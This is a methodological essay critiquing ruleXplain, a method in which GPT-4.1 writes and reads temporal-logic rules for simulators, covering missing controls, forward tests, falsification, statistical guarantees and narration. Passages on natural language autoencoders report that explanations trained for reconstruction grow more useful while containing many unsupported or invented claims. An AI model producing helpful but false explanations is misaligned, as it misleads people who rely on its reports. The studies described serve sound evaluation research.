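The test also runs in the opposite direction to the rules. A rule gives the phase that follows whenever the inputs show certain trends, but the reader starts from the phase and looks for inputs that lead to it. If the reader succeeds, and its input really has the required trends, the rule holds for that input, but it should hold for every input with those trends. Suppose that a peak follows only half of the schedules that satisfy R2's antecedent. R2 is then false, but a reader that happens to choose a schedule from that half will pass the test. Checking the other half requires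 a forward test, which starts from the antecedent.

A good match doesn't show which ruleset is right either. The optimiser's twenty schedules could yield up to twenty different rulesets, each made by describing one schedule's trends and pairing them with the phases of the baseline. A reader that filled in the original numbers would pass the test with all of them, including rulesets that contradict each other on whether early testing was low or high.

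### What the reader contributes

The PySIRTEM ruleset has 12 trend labels, which the reader, GPT-4.1, has to turn into 30 testing rates. For EnergyPlus, it has to turn 26 labels into 200 hourly values. Because GPT-4.1 chooses every number, a good result is partly due to the model rather than the rules, and the plots don't show how much each contributes.

Research on explaining how language models work internally has run into the same difficulty. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) examined methods that use a second model to describe a language model's activations (the numbers inside it as it processes a text). One task was to name the currency of a country mentioned in the text. As a control, they gave the second model the text without any activations. On average over six such tasks, the control was right 64 per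 cent of the time with Llama 3, the same as the better of the two methods, and 68 per cent of the time with Ministral, compared with 61 for that method. The second model could apparently answer from its own knowledge.

S1 is a control of this kind, since the same reader works without rules. It did worse, so GPT-4.1's own knowledge is unlikely to explain the whole result in S2. The conditions with examples have no such control, because Biswas and colleagues tested three of the four combinations of rules and examples and left out examples without rules. This matters because language models can often do without a rule when they have something similar to copy. In *MIRAGE* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024), models saw five examples of a transformation of short lists and had to state the rule or apply it to a new list. With lists of five numbers, Claude 3.5 gave the right result 65 per cent of the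 time but stated the right rule only 22 per cent of the time. The models tested, which are now old, as is GPT-4.1, did better when some of the examples were close to the new case.

Good rules can also score badly if the reader applies them poorly. *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (2023) found that language models were good at proposing rules but poor at applying them, even their own, compared with a program that applied the same rules mechanically. A high error in a reconstruction test is therefore ambiguous too, because it could come from the rules or from the reader.

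ruleXplain has a further complication, which is that GPT-4.1 both writes and reads the rules. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) recommends using different models for the two jobs, because a single model may make the explanations look better than they are. GPT-4.1 may have its own idea of how high a SharpSpike is, and a person or another model might fill in quite different numbers. Giving the final ruleset to a model from another company would test this at almost no cost.

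### Useful explanations with false claims

Better reconstruction may not mean that more of the explanation is true. The closest evidence comes from natural language autoencoders, which are trained using a reconstruction test. One model describes an activation in words, a second rebuilds the activation from the description, and training rewards both for a close match. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained them on Anthropic's Claude models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The descriptions became more informative during training but still contained false claims about the text at a substantial rate.

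Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three open models and got a worse result. As reconstruction improved, the descriptions became more useful, but unsupported claims and writing faults also increased. The correlation between reconstruction quality and an index of these defects was between 0.78 and 0.96. By the end, about 80 per cent of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text the model had read. In one case, the text gave the real name behind the stage name Jonn Hart. The description indicated that the text was about somebody's real name, which helps to rebuild the activation, but gave several invented names.

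Lek and colleagues also tried a different reward, based on how well a description helps recover an activation from a noisy copy. For the Gemma model, the new descriptions were about as useful as the old ones. A language model that saw only the description picked the true continuation of the text out of ten candidates 96.2 per cent of the time with either version. But the share of unsupported or contradicted claims fell from 77.8 per cent with the old descriptions to 60.8 per cent with the new ones. So two sets of explanations can be equally useful to a reader but differ a lot in how much of them is true.

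As in these studies, ruleXplain's loop favors whatever helps the reader, and nothing in it removes a false rule that happens to help. The parallel is loose, because ruleXplain has GPT-4.1 revise rules over a handful of rounds and doesn't train any model, while the claims in these studies were about a text and were judged by another language model.

One way to look for false rules is to delete them one at a time and measure how reconstruction changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this with claims. On average, removing true claims hurt reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the results were too noisy to judge individual claims reliably.

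### The missing controls

The simplest control is random inputs. An analyst would draw perhaps 1,000 testing schedules from the permitted range, run PySIRTEM on all of them and record the errors. Rates drawn independently for each week would vary more from week to week than any schedule GPT-4.1 is likely to write, so some of the schedules should be smooth, such as straight lines and single peaks. The width of the range matters a lot, because random schedules from a narrow range may all land near the baseline. The published prompts have only a placeholder for the range.

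Random inputs also provide a natural zero for a score:

1 − (error with the rules) / (average error of random inputs)

The score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for rules that do no better than chance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues score their autoencoders similarly, with 0 for always guessing the average activation, and the ones they evaluated reached 0.6 to 0.8. In ruleXplain's first experiment, GPT-4.1 had several attempts, so it would be fairer to compare against the best of several random inputs.

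Shuffling the rules would show whether their content matters or only their presence. The analyst keeps the format, windows and phases of the PySIRTEM ruleset but moves the six pairs of trends to different windows. Because R2 and R6 have the same pair, there are 359 other arrangements. GPT-4.1 writes inputs from, say, twenty of them, using the same prompt as for the real rules. If the error is about the same as with the real rules, the improvement over S1 came from having any structured plan.

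Shuffled rules can also mislead a reader, so a large gap between shuffled and real rules doesn't prove that the real ones help. Lek and colleagues deal with this by also testing the reader with no explanation. For rules, the same calculation would be

E(shuffled) − E(real) = [E(none) − E(real)] + [E(shuffled) − E(none)],

where E is the error. The first bracket is the benefit of the real rules and the second is the harm done by the shuffled ones. The "none" condition needs the same step-by-step instructions as the others, which S1 lacks. The same question arises for a later experiment in which Biswas and colleagues deliberately corrupt the rules.

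Replacing GPT-4.1 with a fixed program that picks schedules at random from all those that satisfy the six antecedents would test the rules separately from GPT-4.1's use of them. If most of these schedules produce results close to the baseline, the rules contain the necessary information. If the results vary widely while those from GPT-4.1's inputs are close to the baseline, the information is in the numbers that GPT-4.1 chose.

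Finally, every condition needs repeated runs, because a language model can give a different answer each time. Martí-Pérez and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write a fresh ruleset for each of three runs. On ECG200, the spread around the average was plus or minus 12 percentage points with rules and 19 with examples alone, so a single run of each could easily have favoured either. On Chinatown, the spreads were only 3 and 8 points, which makes the rules' large advantage hard to attribute to chance. For ruleXplain, running twenty new conversations per condition would show how much GPT-4.1's inputs vary, and rerunning the whole procedure a few times would show how much the rulesets vary.

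### An invented example

In an example with made-up numbers, GPT-4.1 writes a testing schedule without the rules, and infections differ from the baseline by 1,000 people every day, which gives a mean squared error of 1,000,000. With the rules, the difference is 300 people a day and the error is 90,000, so the rules seem to have removed 91 per cent of the error. The analyst then adds two of the controls.

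| Source of the inputs | Average error | Reduction compared with no rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no rules | 1,000,000 | – |
| Random schedules | 150,000 | 85% |
| GPT-4.1, shuffled rules | 110,000 | 89% |
| GPT-4.1, real rules | 90,000 | 91% |

Random schedules already remove 85 per cent of the error. Without rules, GPT-4.1 did so badly that almost any other schedule would have been better, perhaps because it copied the shape of the infection curve into the testing rates and pushed them to the edge of the permitted range. Putting the trends in the right windows accounts for only 2 of the 91 percentage points.

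If random inputs score zero, the real rules score 0.40 and the shuffled rules 0.27. The rules look somewhat better on this scale, but they keep about two thirds of their advantage over random inputs even when the trends are in the wrong windows. If the error with the real rules also varied between 60,000 and 130,000 from one conversation to the next, it would take many runs to tell whether the difference between the real and shuffled rules was due to chance.

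The plots of S1 and S2 would look impressive in this example, and the published results don't rule the example out. The controls could equally support ruleXplain. If random schedules had an average error of 900,000 and shuffled rules had an average error of 800,000, most of the improvement would come from the rules.

Biswas and colleagues consider it inapplicable to score their rules against the simulator's actual mechanism, because they don't aim to recover its true rules. They acknowledge that they also don't compare ruleXplain with other rule learners, because their aim is to describe delayed effects, not to predict or classify. They could still run the controls with random schedules and shuffled rules, which need only the simulator and the prompts they already had.

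## Testing each rule directly

A forward test, unlike a reconstruction test, starts from the rule's antecedent. The analyst writes inputs that satisfy the antecedent, runs the simulator on them, and uses a program to check whether the consequent holds. The test needs no language model, so the result doesn't depend on how well a model reads the rule. Biswas and colleagues do not report a forward test for any of their rules.

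### Running a forward test

R1 for PySIRTEM is a convenient example because the Python version given earlier already has fixed thresholds. Low means below 0.04, and SlowRise means a rise of 0.005 to 0.03 a week.

The next step is to find schedules that meet both conditions, and chance would take too long to supply them. If every weekly rate were an independent random number between 0 and 0.25 (an invented range), only about one schedule in 28,000 would qualify. It is easier to construct them:

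```python
def schedule_for_rule_1(rng):
    s = rng.uniform(0, 0.25, 15)
    a = rng.uniform(0, 0.25, 15)
    s[:3] = rng.uniform(0, 0.04, 3)
    a[0] = rng.uniform(0, 0.19)
    a[1] = a[0] + rng.uniform(0.005, 0.03)
    a[2] = a[1] + rng.uniform(0.005, 0.03)
    return s, a

results = []
for _ in range(300):
    s, a = schedule_for_rule_1(rng)
    results.append(rule_1(s, a, simulate(s, a)))
```

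Here `simulate` stands for a run of PySIRTEM, and `rng` is a random number generator. The first three weeks satisfy the rule's antecedent and the other twelve are random. Every result should therefore be "holds" or "violated", and a "not triggered" result means the sampling code has a bug.

Some of the six rules would be much harder to satisfy in a direct test than others. R1's output window closes on day 29, and a testing rate cannot affect infections before it applies, so only the first five weekly values of each rate matter. R1's antecedent restricts three of those five. R6's input window is days 70 to 100, after ten weeks of random testing. By then some of the epidemics may be nearly over while others are still growing, so the same testing pattern would be unlikely to lead to a peak in all of them. R6 could legitimately assume that the testing patterns of R1 to R5 came first, but its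 antecedent would then have to include those patterns, and the rule would apply to far fewer schedules.

### Precision, coverage and lift

A count of successes is hard to interpret without two other numbers. The usual measures are:

- Precision: of the runs that satisfy the antecedent, the share in which the consequent holds.
- Coverage: of all runs, the share that satisfy the antecedent.
- Lift: precision divided by the base rate, which is the share of all runs in which the consequent holds. A lift of 1 means that the antecedent makes no difference.

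Suppose that initial growth follows in 282 of the 300 runs that satisfy R1's antecedent, a precision of 94 per cent. The analyst then draws 300 schedules that don't satisfy the antecedent, and initial growth follows in 270 of them, or 90 per cent. Since hardly any random schedules satisfy the antecedent, the base rate is also about 90 per cent, and the lift is 94/90, or 1.04. R1 is mostly true but explains very little, because infections nearly always grow in those two weeks, whatever the testing rates are.

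Even the difference of four percentage points may be due to chance. With 300 runs in each group, its 95 per cent confidence interval is about zero to eight percentage points.

R1 would not improve anyone's predictions either. Someone who knew only the base rate would predict growth in every run and be right about 90 per cent of the time. Learning R1 would not change those predictions, because growth is the more likely outcome with or without the testing pattern. R1 would therefore score zero on the measure by Mayne and colleagues, which is based only on how much an explanation improves predictions.

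Rules with high precision but no lift also occur in practice. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference with Many Classes*, trained a program to learn one temporal formula for each class of trajectory. One of their data sets has 17,500 artificial trajectories in seven classes. When the training rewarded formulas only for being true of their own class, every trajectory satisfied its class's formula, but the formulas were also true of the other classes. The researchers had to add a penalty for formulas that were true of other classes. ruleXplain's loop has no such penalty, and one could not be computed from its examples because they all have nearly the same output.

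Coverage matters because an analyst can nearly always raise a rule's precision by adding conditions until the antecedent describes only a handful of schedules that happen to work. R1 covers only one in 28,000 random schedules, although it would cover a much larger share of the schedules that a health department might choose, which tend to change gradually. Coverage and the base rate both depend on how the inputs are sampled, so a figure for either means little unless the analyst also publishes the sampling code.

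### Changing only the input that the rule names

The two groups of runs in a forward test can differ in more than the antecedent. If the schedules come from real policies, places that test few people with symptoms may also test few people without symptoms. A rule about one rate could then pass the test because of the other rate's effect. An intervention test avoids this by changing one input and holding everything else constant.

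A logical implication entails nothing about runs in which its antecedent is false. But GPT-4.1 is prompted for the input trends "responsible" for each phase, and calling a trend responsible is a stronger claim. If low testing is responsible for the growth, then increasing testing should delay, weaken or prevent the growth in at least some runs.

For R1, the analyst can take each of the 300 schedules that satisfy the antecedent and make three altered copies. The first has moderate testing of people with symptoms in the first three weeks, the second has flat testing of people without symptoms, and the third has both changes. If growth disappears in the first copy but not in the second, the SlowRise condition is unnecessary and the analyst should drop it from the rule. If growth persists in the first two copies but not in the third, either condition is enough, and the rule needs "or" where it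 has "and". ruleXplain's grammar has no "or", so expressing this would take two rules.

Comparing runs in pairs can also reveal effects that cancel out in the totals. Suppose growth occurs in 282 of the original runs and in 270 of the copies with both changes. The changes may have stopped growth in 12 runs and had no effect in the rest, or they may have stopped it in 30 runs and started it in 18 others. In the second case, the early testing pattern matters in 48 of the 300 schedules, and it would be useful to find out what distinguishes the 30 from the 18.

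The same method could settle whether the five EnergyPlus rules for Decline depend on the weather or only on the time of day. An analyst could give the building its midnight weather at noon and leave the occupancy schedule unchanged. If electricity use declines at noon, the weather is at least part of the explanation. If it still declines only at night, the rules attribute to the weather an effect of the time of day. An analyst can simulate such a day even though no real building will ever have one, which is one advantage of explaining a simulator instead of the world.

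How far to change an input is a matter of judgement. Raising a testing rate from 0.039 to 0.041 makes R1's antecedent false but will hardly affect anyone's infection. Raising it to 0.25 may show an effect that has nothing to do with the boundary between Low and Moderate. It makes sense to try changes of several sizes and plot the results, which also shows whether the threshold is well placed.

### Searching for counterexamples

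A rule in temporal logic, read literally, has no exceptions, so one run that violates it refutes it. Engineers call the search for such a run falsification. The search program tries an input and measures the run's robustness, which is the margin by which the run satisfies the rule. It then looks for inputs that make the margin smaller. When the margin goes below zero, the program has found a counterexample.

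A standard example is a simulated car with an automatic transmission. The inputs are throttle and brake, and one requirement is that the speed never exceeds 120 in the first 20 seconds. Its robustness is 120 minus the highest speed in that period. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) describes each test by seven throttle values and three brake values, spread over 50 seconds. With full throttle for the first three values and none afterwards, the car reaches 119.6, so the robustness is 0.4 and the requirement holds. With full throttle throughout, the car reaches 120.2, so the robustness is -0.2 and the requirement is violated.

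In each round of the search, a language model proposes one input and the simulator runs it. The language model then gets back the robustness, some values of the output, and the "critical time", the moment that determined the robustness. For the near miss above, this would be second 20, when the speed was 119.6. The table gives the average number of simulations before a counterexample turned up, for four of the 21 requirements. The language model, GPT-5-mini, was limited to 100 simulations per attempt, and the other methods to 1,500. Every method made ten attempts.

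| Requirement | Random sampling | Best specialised tool | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car: speed at most 120 for 20 seconds | none found | 4.8 | 1.0 |
| Car: if engine speed stays at or below 3,000 for 30 seconds, speed stays at or below 35 for the first 4 | 74.4 | 7.4 | 3.3 |
| Car: a requirement on gear changes (AT51) | 923.0, in one attempt | 8.7 | none found |
| Neural-network controller (NN) | 38.6 | 2.0 | 97.0, in one attempt |

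The first row shows that forward tests with random inputs can miss a requirement that is easy to violate. Holding the accelerator down violates this one, but ten attempts with up to 1,500 random simulations each found no violation, because ten independent random values are almost never all at the extreme needed to violate it.

Of the 21 requirements, the language model came first or tied for first on 14 and never succeeded on four. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues attribute its failures on gear changes to gears being whole numbers. The robustness then stays at the same value, such as 0.5, for many different inputs, so it doesn't show which way to change them. This matters for how an output phase is defined. If a program reports only whether initial growth occurred, a search has no direction to follow. If it reports how far the fastest weekly growth was above or below 10 per cent, the search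 can look for schedules that lower that number.

The second requirement in the table has the same if-then form as ruleXplain's rules. A run violates it if the engine speed stays low, which makes the antecedent true, but the car goes faster than 35 within four seconds. An open model, gpt-oss-20b, derived this from the formula in its written reasoning. Because engine speed is an output, the search has to satisfy the antecedent indirectly, through the throttle. ruleXplain's antecedents are about inputs only, so a search can stay among schedules that satisfy the antecedent, as the sampling code above does. This rules out vacuous passes, and the search can use every simulation to try to make the consequent fail.

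Much of the language model's advantage came from general knowledge about cars. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, needed 25.2 simulations on average to find a violation of the speed limit when its prompt contained only numbered inputs and robustness values, and it failed in one attempt out of ten. When the prompt also contained the requirement and names such as "throttle" and "brake", it needed an average of 1.4. On one requirement about a line of cars that follow each other, however, adding the same information reduced the number of successful attempts from ten out of ten to five.

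Hiding the variable names, as ruleXplain does, is unnecessary in a search for counterexamples. If a language model suggests a schedule because of something about testing in its training data, running the simulator will still show whether the schedule breaks the rule, and a wrong suggestion wastes one run. The search could also be done without a language model. The optimiser that finds ruleXplain's examples could look for counterexamples by minimising a rule's robustness, which would be faster if simulator runs are short, since GPT-5-mini took 82 seconds per round on the car.

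When the search finds a counterexample, the next refinement prompt can include the schedule, the infection curve, the rule it broke, and when and by how much it broke it. This is much more specific than ruleXplain's current feedback, which concerns the error of the whole curve. The language model can respond by adding a condition to the antecedent, changing the phase or withdrawing the rule. It can also widen the output window until the counterexample fits. A 60-day window would make most of the rules very hard to break, but growth, peaks and declines would also be common in 60 days whatever the testing rates were. The program should therefore recalculate the lift after every repair.

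A rule that is right 94 per cent of the time fails in about one run in seventeen, so a single counterexample is not informative. It is more useful to collect fifty and look for what they have in common. If infections failed to grow mainly when testing of people without symptoms started above 0.15, the rule is missing a condition on that testing.

### What a run of successes guarantees

Even if the search finds no failures and the rule holds in every run of a forward test, the rule could still fail in untried runs. A short calculation gives an upper limit on how many.

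Let p be the true failure rate, the share of all runs satisfying the antecedent in which the consequent fails. One random run succeeds with probability 1 − p, so n independent runs all succeed with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If p were 5 per cent, 58 runs would all succeed with probability 0.95⁵⁸, or 0.051, and 59 runs with probability 0.95⁵⁹, or 0.048. If p were higher, a clean record would be even less likely. So after 59 runs without a failure, an analyst can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 5 per cent. To get the limit down to 1 per cent, n has to satisfy 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives

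n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1,

or 299 runs. A good approximation for small failure rates is 3/p. There is a similar calculation for records with failures in them. With 18 failures in 300 runs, as in the example of R1, the failure rate is below about 9 per cent with the same confidence.

The number of possible inputs doesn't appear in the formula. Fifty-nine runs are enough for a simulator with two inputs or two thousand. Three conditions come with this convenience:

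- The limit holds only for the distribution that the runs came from. If all of the random attempts on the car used their full 1,500 simulations, the speed requirement passed 15,000 random tests, so its failure rate for such inputs is below 0.02 per cent. This is perfectly correct, and no comfort to anyone who drives with the accelerator down.
- The rule and its thresholds have to be final before the runs start. Runs that helped to choose or repair the rule don't count, and neither do runs from a search for counterexamples, because each depends on the ones before.
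- The confidence level applies to one rule. If each of six rules passes 59 runs, the chance that at least one of the six limits is wrong could be as high as 30 per cent. For 95 per cent confidence in all six limits together, each rule needs 94 runs without a failure.

A sensible test for PySIRTEM would sample from at least two distributions, one with independent weekly rates and one with smooth schedules that resemble real policies, and report a limit for each.

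### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction attaches a guarantee to the output of almost any learned model. *Learning Temporal Logic Predicates from Data with Statistical Guarantees* (Soroka, Sinha and Lall, 2025) applies it to temporal formulas learned from trajectories. The method gives a guaranteed margin as well as a pass or fail, and it still works when some trajectories violate the formula.

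To test R1, the analyst could make 99 new runs that satisfy the antecedent and record the growth in infections in each run's fastest week, counting only weeks that start from a new high. Suppose the fifth-lowest of the 99 values is 12 per cent. Then growth in the next run will be at least 12 per cent with a probability of at least 95 per cent, because that run is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and only five of those places are below the fifth-lowest value. If the fifth-lowest value were 7 per cent, "at least 10 per cent" would be too high for this level of reliability, and the analyst could publish the rule with 7 instead.

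The argument holds only if the new run comes from the same source as the 99, so that nothing distinguishes it from them in advance, a condition statisticians call exchangeability. A change of testing policy would violate this condition and would also invalidate the limit from 59 runs. The two guarantees differ slightly in meaning, because the 95 per cent in conformal prediction is an average over all the sets of 99 runs the analyst might have drawn. An unlucky set will give a somewhat lower figure.

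Wang and colleagues use conformal prediction to produce a short list of classes for each trajectory, and they guarantee, with a chosen probability, that the list includes the true class. This guarantee is easy to misread, because it does not cover whether the trajectory satisfies the formula for its class. In their data on a robot arm, the formula for the "rotate" task had a height limit slightly outside the range of the recorded movements. None of the test trajectories for that task satisfied the formula, so it misdescribed all of them, but the system still classified 71 per cent correctly because it picks the class whose formulas fit least badly. On the artificial trajectories, the system classified 99.5 per cent correctly, but only 69.5 per cent had the full pattern of true and false formulas that their class required.

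An overall guarantee can also hide a bad rule. When Wang and colleagues aimed for 90 per cent and used one threshold for all seven artificial classes, six classes reached the target but the seventh reached only 46 per cent. With a separate threshold for each class, the worst class reached 87 per cent. Similarly, if five of the six PySIRTEM rules always held and the sixth held half the time, the average would still be 92 per cent, so each rule needs its own set of runs.

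### Proof for every input

Sampling and search can both miss a rare failure. Only a proof covers every permitted input, and it has to use the model's internals. The common approach is reachability analysis, in which a program tracks a whole set of states rather than a single run. At each step, it calculates a region that is certain to contain every state the model could be in. If no part of any region violates the rule, the rule holds for all permitted inputs. The regions have to be slightly too large to avoid missing a possible state, and the excess can accumulate until they are too large to show whether the rule holds.

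This is feasible for some neural networks, because the weights specify the entire calculation and a program can pass a range of inputs through one layer at a time. For systems of equations, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026) covers six tools that worked on seven benchmark problems with nonlinear dynamics. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues mention that the question is undecidable for many practical systems, meaning no program can answer it in every case, and that this is one reason engineers rely on falsification.

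PySIRTEM's delays make a proof harder, because the state on any day includes part of the past. R1 would be the natural rule to try first, because its proof would need to cover only 29 days and ten testing rates, while a proof of R6 would need to cover all 100 days and all thirty rates. A proof for EnergyPlus is much less promising, since it combines heat flows, equipment, schedules and control systems in one large program. Engineers could instead prove the rule for a small neural-network surrogate, but they would still have to find out how much the surrogate differs from EnergyPlus.

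### Three meanings of "verifiable"

Biswas and colleagues describe ruleXplain's rules as "verifiable" in their abstract. This can mean that a rule is well formed, so a program can read it; that it is checkable, so a program can work out for any run whether the rule holds, fails or doesn't apply; or that somebody has checked it.

The published rules are well formed, meaning that they use the permitted labels and symbols in the required order. This does not show that any of them describes the simulator correctly.

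Checking the rules requires defining the trends and phases numerically and deciding how to handle "always SlowRise", the days that two input windows share, and the window that extends past the end of the run. This is perhaps a day's work for somebody who knows the simulators.

Checking the rules then mostly takes computer time. With 300 runs that satisfy each rule's antecedent and 300 that don't, the six PySIRTEM rules need 3,600 simulations. The published experiments don't include a precision, a base rate or a count of violations for any single rule.

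### From a checked rule to a sentence

Few people who need to know about testing policy will read temporal logic, so the checked rules will be translated into prose, probably by a language model. The checks don't cover that translation.

In *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, Huang and Deng (2026) studied this step in a very simple setting. A logic solver determined whether a set of conditions could all be true together, a second program confirmed the answer, and a language model reported it to the user. They tested five small models, with 8 to 20 billion parameters. Without misleading text in the prompt, four of the models always reported the right conclusion, and Llama 3.1 8B reversed it in 4 of 240 cases. Misleading text next to the solver's answer made reversals much more common in all five models. In many of these reversals, the model repeated the solver's answer correctly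 and then drew the opposite conclusion. Huang and Deng recommend that a program, rather than the language model, write the conclusion whenever it follows mechanically from the checked result.

A yes-or-no answer is among the easiest results for a language model to report. A forward test is harder to report accurately because its result includes two time windows, two trends, a precision, a base rate and a sampling distribution, and the model can misstate or omit any of them.

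Pan, Meng and Suk (2026), in *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model*, audit longer texts. Their language model estimates how much a student would gain from advanced mathematics courses and explains the estimate in a paragraph. The explanation has to match a ledger that breaks the estimate down into contributions, such as −0.04 for high previous achievement. The audit has four layers:

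- The contributions have to add up to the estimate, and every number in the text has to come from the ledger.
- The factors that the text names have to be the ones with real influence.
- The recommendation has to agree with the right decision, or with the original model's decision where nobody knows the right one.
- A separate count covers the most harmful mistake, which is recommending the courses to students who would be worse off.

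Of the explanations for 1,834 students, 98.8 per cent passed the checks on the text. The rest had small errors, such as a word meaning "raises" next to a negative contribution. To get this result, the researchers rejected or repaired every training text that failed the audit. They also gave the model that wrote those texts a fixed list of phrases for describing the direction of each effect, so that it couldn't make up reasons for the effects. For comparison, they cite an audit of credit-scoring documents in which language models reversed the signs of contributions even with carefully designed prompts.

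A text can match its ledger and still be wrong if the ledger is wrong. Pan and colleagues also ran simulations in which they knew the true effects. With a realistic statistical model as the source, 99.8 per cent of the explanations passed the checks on the text, but about a quarter of the factors in them had no influence on the effect. In the version where nearly everybody benefited, the language model recommended the courses to every student they would harm, and the statistical model had already recommended them to 93 per cent of those students. Auditing ruleXplain's prose is therefore of little use until somebody has tested the rules.

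The first two layers would apply to rules with few changes. A program can compare every date, percentage and direction in the text with the log of the forward test, and it can reject any condition that made no difference in the intervention tests. A fixed list of phrases would also help, because a language model describing R1 is likely to add that low testing lets infected people go undetected, which may be true but was not covered by any of the tests.

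Omissions are harder to catch. The sentence "When testing of people with symptoms stayed low and testing of people without symptoms rose slowly, infections grew in 94 per cent of runs" matches the log, but most readers would conclude that the testing pattern causes the growth. Adding "compared with 90 per cent of other runs" avoids misleading them. A program can enforce this by rejecting any text that gives a rule's precision without the base rate, or by generating the sentence from a template.

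## How well the explanations hold for unseen behaviour

A ruleset that accounts for one epidemic curve may be useless for the next one. How much a new test can show depends on what is new about it. For PySIRTEM, there are three cases:

- New inputs of the same kind, such as more testing schedules drawn from the permitted range in the same way as before. The limit on the failure rate after 59 clean runs covers only this case.
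- New output patterns, such as an epidemic that peaks six weeks later or has no second wave. The testing rates may stay within the old range, but the ruleset has never had to account for such a curve.
- Inputs outside the fitted range, such as testing rates twice as high as any in the examples, or a different infection rate, which was the same in all of ruleXplain's examples.

An explanation's success in one case is weak evidence that it will hold in others. For example, the formulas x and |x| agree on every positive number, so only a negative test input can show that they differ.

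### Two new epidemic curves

In their third experiment, which is mainly about new output patterns, Biswas and colleagues used PySIRTEM to make two new infection curves. The first stays low for a long time, then peaks sharply, with no resurgence. Its phases are easy to recognise but come at different times from those in the baseline. The second also stays low for a long time, then grows mildly, dips slightly and ends in a high, late resurgence. Biswas and colleagues say its phases "cannot be directly mapped to the ruleset".

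In the condition they call E1, GPT-4.1 received the final PySIRTEM ruleset without any examples and wrote testing rates for each new curve. In E2, it did the same with a ruleset that the researchers had deliberately altered:

| Rule | Input window (days) | Original trends (with symptoms, without) | Altered trends (with symptoms, without) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0–14 | Low, SlowRise | SharpSpike, Low |
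| R2 | 14–28 | Moderate, SlowRise | HighStable, HighStable |
| R3 | 28–42 | SharpSpike, Low | Low, DipThenRise |
| R4 | 42–56 | DipThenRise, Low | SharpSpike, HighStable |
| R5 | 56–70 | SlowRise, HighStable | Moderate, Low |
| R6 | 70–100 | Moderate, SlowRise | HighStable, HighStable |

With the original rules, the simulated infections followed both new curves with what the paper calls reasonable accuracy. With the altered rules, they were much further off in both timing and size. The paper presents these results as plots, without error values or repeated runs.

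The altered rules are a useful control because they change only the twelve input trends and keep every time window and output phase. If GPT-4.1 had ignored the rules and worked from the target curve alone, E1 and E2 should have been about the same. The difference suggests that GPT-4.1 used the trends, and that not just any structured plan would have done as well.

Biswas and colleagues didn't have GPT-4.1 write inputs for the new curves without rules, so the altered rules may have done harm without the original ones having helped. The altered rules also call for far more testing. HighStable appears five times in them, including for both testing rates in the last 30 days, but only once in the original rules. An input that follows the altered rules could miss the target because the overall level is wrong, regardless of the timing. Moving the original pairs of trends to different windows would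 have avoided most of this problem. The prompts may have differed too. E1 had no examples, but the prompt listed for E2 has a place for them, and examples of how to produce the old curve could have misled GPT-4.1.

No one checked that the altered rules are false, either. Under the altered R2, if testing of both groups stays high in days 14 to 28, a peak forms in days 29 to 43. If the infection rate produces a peak in those two weeks regardless of the testing rates, the altered rule is as true as the original.

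### Rules with the wrong dates

The success in E1 is hard to interpret because the written rules don't fit the new curves. Suppose infections in the first new curve start to grow on day 45. R1 predicts growth in days 15 to 29, so if R1 is true, an input that satisfies its antecedent cannot produce this curve. R1 doesn't specify what to do instead. R5 has the same problem because it predicts a resurgence that the first curve doesn't have.

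GPT-4.1 therefore couldn't have reached the target by applying the rules as written. It was prompted to find a rule for each phase of the target, so it probably matched the phases by name and moved the trends to new dates. For growth on day 45, it might have put R1's testing pattern in days 30 to 44. This is a sensible use of the rules, but it creates a different ruleset, with sliding windows, that nobody wrote down or tested. GPT-4.1 also had to decide how long each phase lasts and which rules to drop.

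The result for the second curve is even harder to attribute to the rules. If the curve's phases don't correspond to any rule, GPT-4.1 had to work without one, so a good match mostly reflects its own ability.

Biswas and colleagues also varied the infection rate to produce the new curves, so the experiment combines a new output pattern with a condition outside the fitted range. The paper doesn't specify which infection rate the simulator used when it ran GPT-4.1's inputs. If it used the new rate, that rate may have caused most of the delay in the peak, with the testing rates contributing little. If it used the old rate, GPT-4.1 delayed the peak through testing alone, which would be a much more impressive result.

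A cleaner experiment would fix the re-timed rules in advance. For example, R1 could become "if this testing pattern holds for two weeks while infections are still low, growth begins within the next two weeks". A program, not GPT-4.1, would then choose the dates for the patterns in about twenty new curves, all with the old infection rate. If the resulting inputs did better than inputs written without rules, the improvement would be due to the re-timed rules.

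### Functions with hidden exceptions

PySIRTEM has no official ruleset to compare with GPT-4.1's rules. Some researchers avoid this problem by testing explanations on systems whose rules they know because they built or chose them. An early example is *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 2,275 functions: 1,000 on numbers, 1,000 on strings of letters, and 275 that imitate parts of neural networks, for instance by scoring how closely a word relates to road transport. A language model could run each function on inputs it chose and then had to describe the function. For the number and string functions, it also had to write Python code that did the same thing.

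There were three tests:

- For numbers, a program ran the code on inputs between −128 and 128. The code passed if its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the average squared value of the real function.
- For strings, a program ran the code on ten inputs and accepted only exact matches.
- For descriptions in words, another language model saw the description and three input-output pairs, only one of which came from the function described. It had to pick that pair, which it would do a third of the time by guessing.

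The best agent, based on GPT-4, failed to describe 48 per cent of the functions adequately. Its code passed for 33 per cent of the numeric functions and 23 per cent of the string functions, but its descriptions of the same string functions succeeded 82 per cent of the time. The description test is lenient because it involves picking one pair out of three, and a rough description is often enough to rule out the other two. GPT-4 is long out of date, so these figures don't show what current models can do, but the leniency of the tests doesn't depend on the model.

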